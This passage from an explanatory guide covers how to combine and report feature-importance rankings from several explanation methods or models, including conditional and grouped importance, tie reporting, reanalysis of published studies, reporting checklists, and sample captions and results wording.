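|---|---|---|
| Drop correlated features and retrain | A model still in development | The ranking describes a new model |
| Use conditional importance | Finding what a feature adds to its neighbours | Near-copies can all score close to zero |
| Rank groups of features | An existing model with clear groups | The ranking hides differences within a group |
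| Report a tie | Conclusions about the data | The analyst may have to train dozens of models |

### Conditional importance

Conditional importance measures what a feature adds beyond the information in related features. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a score. For each feature, the method selects a few closely related neighbours, then estimates how much information about the model's output the feature adds beyond those neighbours (U) and how much the feature and its neighbours provide together (J). The score is 2U ÷ (U + J), which is 0 if the feature adds nothing and 1 if only the feature adds information.

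The researchers tested the score on 4,000 rows of simulated household electricity data in which four features determined the target. They added between 5 and 40 slightly noisy copies of the strongest feature, then checked whether the original four stayed in the same order. The table gives their results, converted to the average number of feature pairs, out of six, that changed order.

| Copies added | MCIR | Mutual information | PCIR |
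|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 4 | 3 |

Mutual information measures how much information each feature gives about the output on its own. PCIR, an older score, also doesn't take neighbouring features into account. MCIR was the most stable with ten or more copies, although it still reversed more than one pair on average. Mutual information did better with five copies.

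The comparison with mutual information is hard to interpret because it doesn't isolate how well each score handles correlated features. Mutual information considers one feature at a time, so extra copies can change its ranking of features only by changing the model's output or through estimation error.

A second experiment shows more directly how correlated features can widen an IQR. Sengupta and colleagues compared how much credit different methods gave to proxies, features that mostly repeat information from the original ones. MCIR gave them 1.3% of the total, and a method that measures the loss from leaving each feature out gave them 0.9%. Shapley effects, which divide the variation in the output among the features, gave them 66%. An analyst who combined these methods could easily find wide IQRs for the proxies.

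Giving credit to proxies did not make a ranking worse in a feature-removal test. When the researchers removed features in ranked order, performance fell about as fast with Shapley effects as with MCIR, and more slowly with the leave-one-out method.

The main drawback of conditional scores is that they can miss important features that have duplicates. In the thermometer example, two exact copies both get an MCIR score of zero if each is a neighbour of the other, even if together they are the most important input. The scores are also hard to estimate. Two ways of estimating MCIR on the electricity data agreed on only about six of the top ten features. One of these methods took less than half a second for 20 features but about seven and a half minutes for 561.

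Caraker and colleagues proved that the impossibility theorem also applies to conditional SHAP when two correlated features have equal causal effects and symmetrical roles. It is less clear how different the effects must be for the order to become stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, the order changes 48% of the time in one of their simulations and never changes in another.

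### Ranking groups

An analyst can score near-copies together instead of dividing credit between them. Flora and colleagues demonstrate two versions of grouped permutation importance. "Grouped" importance shuffles all the features in a group together, preserving the relationships among them, and measures how much the model's performance drops. "Grouped only" importance shuffles everything outside the group and measures how well the model performs with the group alone.

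In the storm models, features measured inside the storm were the most important group, especially under the grouped-only version. Features of the surrounding environment scored much higher under the grouped version than under the grouped-only version. They contributed little alone, but the models performed worse without them. In the road model, temperature features mattered more than radiation features under both versions.

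Grouping resolves the disagreement in the thermometer example. Shuffling both thermometers together adds 72 to the error in either model, while shuffling wind adds 32. Their combined SHAP score is 6, compared with 4 for wind. The pair therefore ranks first under both methods in both models.

For SHAP, the analyst should add up the group's signed scores for each prediction before taking absolute values. In the invented hail example, the two reflectivity features' scores partly cancel, so together they have an average absolute score of 1. Averaging their absolute scores separately and then adding them would give 3, as if the two effects reinforced each other.

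Choosing the groups is the difficult part. scikit-explain can form them automatically by clustering correlated features, and its guide uses ten clusters. Flora and colleagues prefer groups chosen by hand, such as storm and environment, because they are easier to understand. A large group can rank first simply because it contains more features, so the analyst should choose the groups before seeing the scores and report the members of each group.

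### Reporting a tie

When the question is about the data, the analyst can train many models and leave features unordered if their average scores are too close. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models when a pair of features looks unstable. To test a pair, they divide the average gap between the two scores by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the gap divided by the square root of the number of models. If the result is below 1.96, they report a tie.

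They recommend the mean over models because, when scores follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more models to be equally stable. The median is safer if some of the models may be faulty. The 57% figure also assumes that the scores are independent draws from one distribution, so it is not a reason to replace the median with the mean when combining different explanation methods.

Averaging over 25 models may not be enough to stabilise the order of correlated features. With 25 models, the two measures of tumour size still changed order 29.8% of the time. The reported rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so averaging all of them would always give the same result. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models to reduce the rate to 5%.

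A tie is appropriate for features that could replace each other, such as the two thermometers. But it would be misleading for the two reflectivity features in the hail model, because one corrects the other and the model needs both.

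## Reporting the result so that others can judge it

Readers can't check a median rank or an IQR without the individual ranks used to calculate it. Two studies from September 2026 combined rankings by median and printed the separate ranks of their leading features, so readers can check the summaries for those features.

### What two published rankings show

In *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, Bamodu, Nezam and Chung (2026) trained models to tell malignant from benign breast tumours, using 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 samples. They ranked the features by SHAP in a random forest and two gradient-boosting models, XGBoost and LightGBM. They combined the ranks by mean, median and geometric mean (the cube root of the three ranks multiplied together). The table shows six of the 15 features they list, with the means recalculated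 and the IQR added. "Worst" refers to the average of the three largest nuclei.

| Feature | XGBoost | Random forest | LightGBM | Mean | Geometric mean | Median | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Worst concave points | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst area | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst texture | 4 | 12 | 6 | 7.33 | 6.6 | 6 | 4 |
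| Mean smoothness | 9 | 20 | 10 | 13 | 12.2 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Compactness error | 15 | 28 | 13 | 18.67 | 17.6 | 15 | 7.5 |

The same three features rank highest under every rule, and none of them falls below third in any model. The ranks of worst texture vary much more between models, which its median of 6 alone would not show. Bamodu and colleagues report the greatest disagreement for mean smoothness, but the ranks of compactness error span 15 places, compared with 11 for mean smoothness. A column showing the spread would have made this clear.

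Because the paper prints the ranks, readers can also find an error in its correlations. The paper reports Spearman correlations for the 15 listed features of 0.86 between the two boosting models, 0.82 between XGBoost and the random forest, and 0.67 between LightGBM and the random forest. These are ordinary correlations of the original ranks out of 30. Spearman's correlation requires ranking the 15 features again from 1 to 15, which gives 0.90, 0.83 and 0.78. The boosting models still agree most closely, but the random forest and LightGBM agree more closely than the paper suggests.

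The list contains only XGBoost's top 15, so it leaves out the features that the random forest ranked sixth and seventh. Every omitted feature ranks 16th or lower in XGBoost and 14th or lower in LightGBM, so none can have a median rank better than 14. The top of the list is therefore correct, but readers can't see some large disagreements further down.

With three rankings, linear interpolation puts the first quartile halfway between the lowest and middle ranks, and the third quartile halfway between the middle and highest. The middle rank cancels in the subtraction, so the IQR is half the range. For worst texture, the ranks run from 4 to 12 and the quartiles are 5 and 9, so the IQR is 4. The quartile rule that leaves out the median gives the full range, 8. Either way, the IQR depends only on the two extreme ranks, so printing all three ranks is clearer.

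In *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026) trained models on 808 features of 476 formulations to predict whether tiny fat particles that carry RNA into the body would accumulate mainly in the liver. They took the median of each feature's SHAP ranks from logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost. They gave features with equal scores in one model the average of their ranks, and ordered features with equal medians by their average share of importance across the models.

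Because the paper states these rules, a reader can make sense of some strange ranks. The feature in seventh place, a measure of structural complexity called IL-BertzCT, has ranks of 735, 9 and 6, which give a median of 9 and an IQR of 364.5. A rank of 735 is the average of places 662 to 808, so 147 features apparently scored zero in logistic regression. By the same arithmetic, a rank of 525.5 in XGBoost means that 566 features share last place. Both ranks mean that the model did not use the feature, although they are more than 200 places apart.

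Mehradfar and colleagues report no measure of spread and describe the models' agreement on the leading features as substantial. Yet logistic regression ranks their top seven features 17th, 59th, 6th, 36th, 1st, 148th and 735th. The two tree-based models mostly determine the median. Retraining on the top 20 features also suggests that the combined ranking reflects the tree-based models more than logistic regression. On a performance scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the random forest stayed at 0.866 and XGBoost fell only from 0.874 to 0.851, but logistic regression fell from 0.839 to 0.724.

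Both studies applied one explanation method, SHAP, to several models, so the spread in their rankings shows how much the models differ in the features they rely on. The IQR in the weather study shows how much the rankings from several methods differ for one model. IL-BertzCT may be useless to logistic regression and important to the random forest, in which case all three rankings are correct. A chart title such as "Median SHAP rank across three models" makes clear what varies.

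### A checklist for each method

Many published studies do not even name the explanation method they used. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 77 studies that predicted infections after surgery. For 15 of the 62 models that needed a separate explanation method, the researchers did not clearly state which one they had used. Many studies also reported "feature importance" without saying what it measured.

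Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that divide a prediction among its features. Three items define the question:

1. The model and the output it explains, such as a probability or a raw score.
2. What counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling of the scores.
3. The baseline or reference data.

Four describe the method:

4. How it removes a feature.
5. The path or sampling scheme it uses.
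6. The mathematical properties it satisfies, such as scores that add up to the prediction's distance from the baseline.
7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error.

The last three concern the evidence:

8. A sanity check, such as whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. Known weaknesses that apply to this case.

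In their one-paragraph example for a credit model, they specify 14 features, 1,000 reference records and an exact SHAP calculation. They also warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores understate the joint effect of these two features.

The proposed checklist is for explanations of single predictions and doesn't cover combined rankings, but an analyst can still complete it once for each method. For permutation importance, the performance measure replaces the model output, and the number of shuffles goes under item 7. Studies of clinical software can also use *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, which lists 14 items and the recommended section of a paper for each.

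### What a combined ranking needs as well

| Item | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and settings | The checklist details for each method, and whether it measures importance or relevance | Different settings can produce different rankings |
| Number of features | The total, and how many score zero under each method | Ninth place means little in a list of ten and a lot in a list of 808 |
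| Individual ranks | Every method's rank for every feature, and which end of the scale is best | Readers can recalculate the summary and see clusters |
| Quartile and tie rules | The exact rules, including how the final list orders equal medians | The quartile rule alone can double an IQR |
| Repeats | The number of runs, what changed between them and how far the ranks moved | Random error can look like disagreement between methods |
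| Correlated groups | The members of each group and its combined score | Near-copies can divide credit and all look unimportant |
| Choice of k | The rule, and whether the analyst set it in advance | A cut-off chosen afterwards can exaggerate agreement |
| Excluded methods | The reason, the timing of the decision and the result with the method included | Exclusions can remove inconvenient rankings |

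For long lists, the individual ranks can go in a downloadable file. The file should show whether rank 1 means most or least important, because Neuhof and Benjamini give the most important feature the highest number instead of 1. Combining their ranks with ordinary ones without first reversing one set would make perfect agreement look like perfect disagreement.

Stating a rule also lets readers object to it. *Black Box Model Explanations and the Human Interpretability Expectations* (2022) compared six methods on a homicide-prediction model with 35 features and ordered tied features by name. Ordering by name makes the results repeatable, but it can create false agreement between methods, as can leaving ties in column order.

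The nanoparticle study shows why a report should identify groups of correlated features. Two of its features, IL-NumAmideBonds and IL-fr amide, both measure a chemical group called an amide. They tie at 15.5 under logistic regression, but the random forest ranks them 2nd and 11th, and XGBoost ranks them 36th and 92nd. The combined list ranks them 9th and 10th, which readers could mistake for two separate findings. A combined amide score would show how much the models rely on the shared information.

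Simple consistency checks help too. In the diabetes study, Kishore and Navaneethan report a p-value of 0.737 for a rank correlation of 0.24 and a p-value of 0.350 for one of 0.15. Both correlations cover 12 features, so the one further from zero should have the smaller p-value. The correct p-values are about 0.45 for the correlation of 0.24 and 0.64 for the correlation of 0.15. Recalculating the statistics from the final table before publication will catch such errors.

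### Wording the conclusion

Modhukur, Patel and Lingasamy (2026), in *Beyond XAI*, propose that a claim should be worded no more strongly than its evidence supports. They apply this rule to an earlier study by some of the same authors. Its title called the gene NR5A1 a candidate biomarker and druggable target for ovarian cancer. The supporting laboratory test covered 18 genes in only ten tumours and did not correct for testing multiple genes. Under their rule, NR5A1 is only a "model-important feature" until better evidence is available.

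Agreement between explanation methods is also limited evidence that a model is right. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* treats the top three features shared by SHAP and LIME as validation, but both methods explain the same model, so they would agree just as well if it had learned something false about heart failure. A different sample might also have changed the top three, because LIME's average scores came from only 50 cases and were close for its third and fourth features (0.132 for age and 0.124 for anaemia).

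Causal language is another common problem. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have claimed that a feature caused a prediction, or that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. Feature scores alone can't support either claim. Replacing "drives the disease" with "ranks high in this model" usually corrects the sentence.

### A model caption and results paragraph

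The following caption suits a chart of the eight-feature example. A real caption would also name the model and replace M1 to M7 with the names of the methods.

> **Ranks of eight features under seven explanation methods.** Rank 1 is the most important. Dots show each method's rank, black lines show the medians, and grey bars run from the first to the third quartile, calculated by linear interpolation. C and D have equal medians. The bars show how much these methods disagree about one model and are not confidence intervals. Each method ran once on the same data. The supplement gives the settings and all 56 ranks.

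The results paragraph can then concentrate on what the ranks support:

> Six of the seven methods ranked A first, and the other ranked it second. All seven placed A, C, D and E in their top five. B had a median rank of 2 and an IQR of 5.5. M1 to M4 ranked it first or second, but M5 to M7 ranked it seventh or eighth, so its position is unresolved. Leaving out any one of M1 to M4 changes B's median to 4.5. Leaving out any single method moves no other feature's median by more than half a place. We did not retrain the model or repeat the analysis on new data, so the ranks may not apply to other models or samples.

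Leaving out one method at a time takes only a few minutes in a spreadsheet and shows that B holds second place by a narrow majority.

### A faulty version

The left column of this table contains a badly written results paragraph, one sentence per row.

| Faulty sentence | Error |
|---|---|
| "All the methods agreed that A was the most important feature (IQR 0)." | M1 ranked A second. An IQR of 0 doesn't mean that every rank is the same. |
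| "B was clearly the second most important feature." | Three of the seven methods ranked B seventh or eighth. |
| "Its true rank lies between 2 and 7.5 (95% confidence interval)." | These are quartiles of the chosen methods' ranks, not limits with a 95% guarantee. |
| "C was more important than D because its IQR was smaller." | Their medians are equal. A smaller IQR means closer agreement about a feature, not greater importance. |
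| "Reducing A and B would therefore improve patients' outcomes." | The ranks describe what the model uses. A claim about treatment needs causal evidence, such as a trial. |

The last error can do the most harm, because someone may act on it. Even if a hospital model is accurate, every explanation method might rank a drug first because doctors prescribe it to the sickest patients. Stopping the drug could then make those patients sicker.

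### Questions for a reviewer

1. What varies between the rankings: the explanation method, the model, the data or the random seed? Does the text interpret the spread accordingly?
2. Do the printed ranks reproduce the medians, IQRs and correlations?
3. Does the main conclusion survive leaving out any one method, or counting closely related methods as one?
4. Do any of the leading features have ranks in two separate clusters, and do the authors explain why?
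5. Are the widest spreads among features that matter to the model, or among features with scores near zero?
6. Could a near-copy of a leading feature have taken its place if the authors had retrained the model?
7. Did the authors choose the methods and k before they saw the rankings?
8. Would each claim about the world still have support if the authors removed the feature ranking from the paper?
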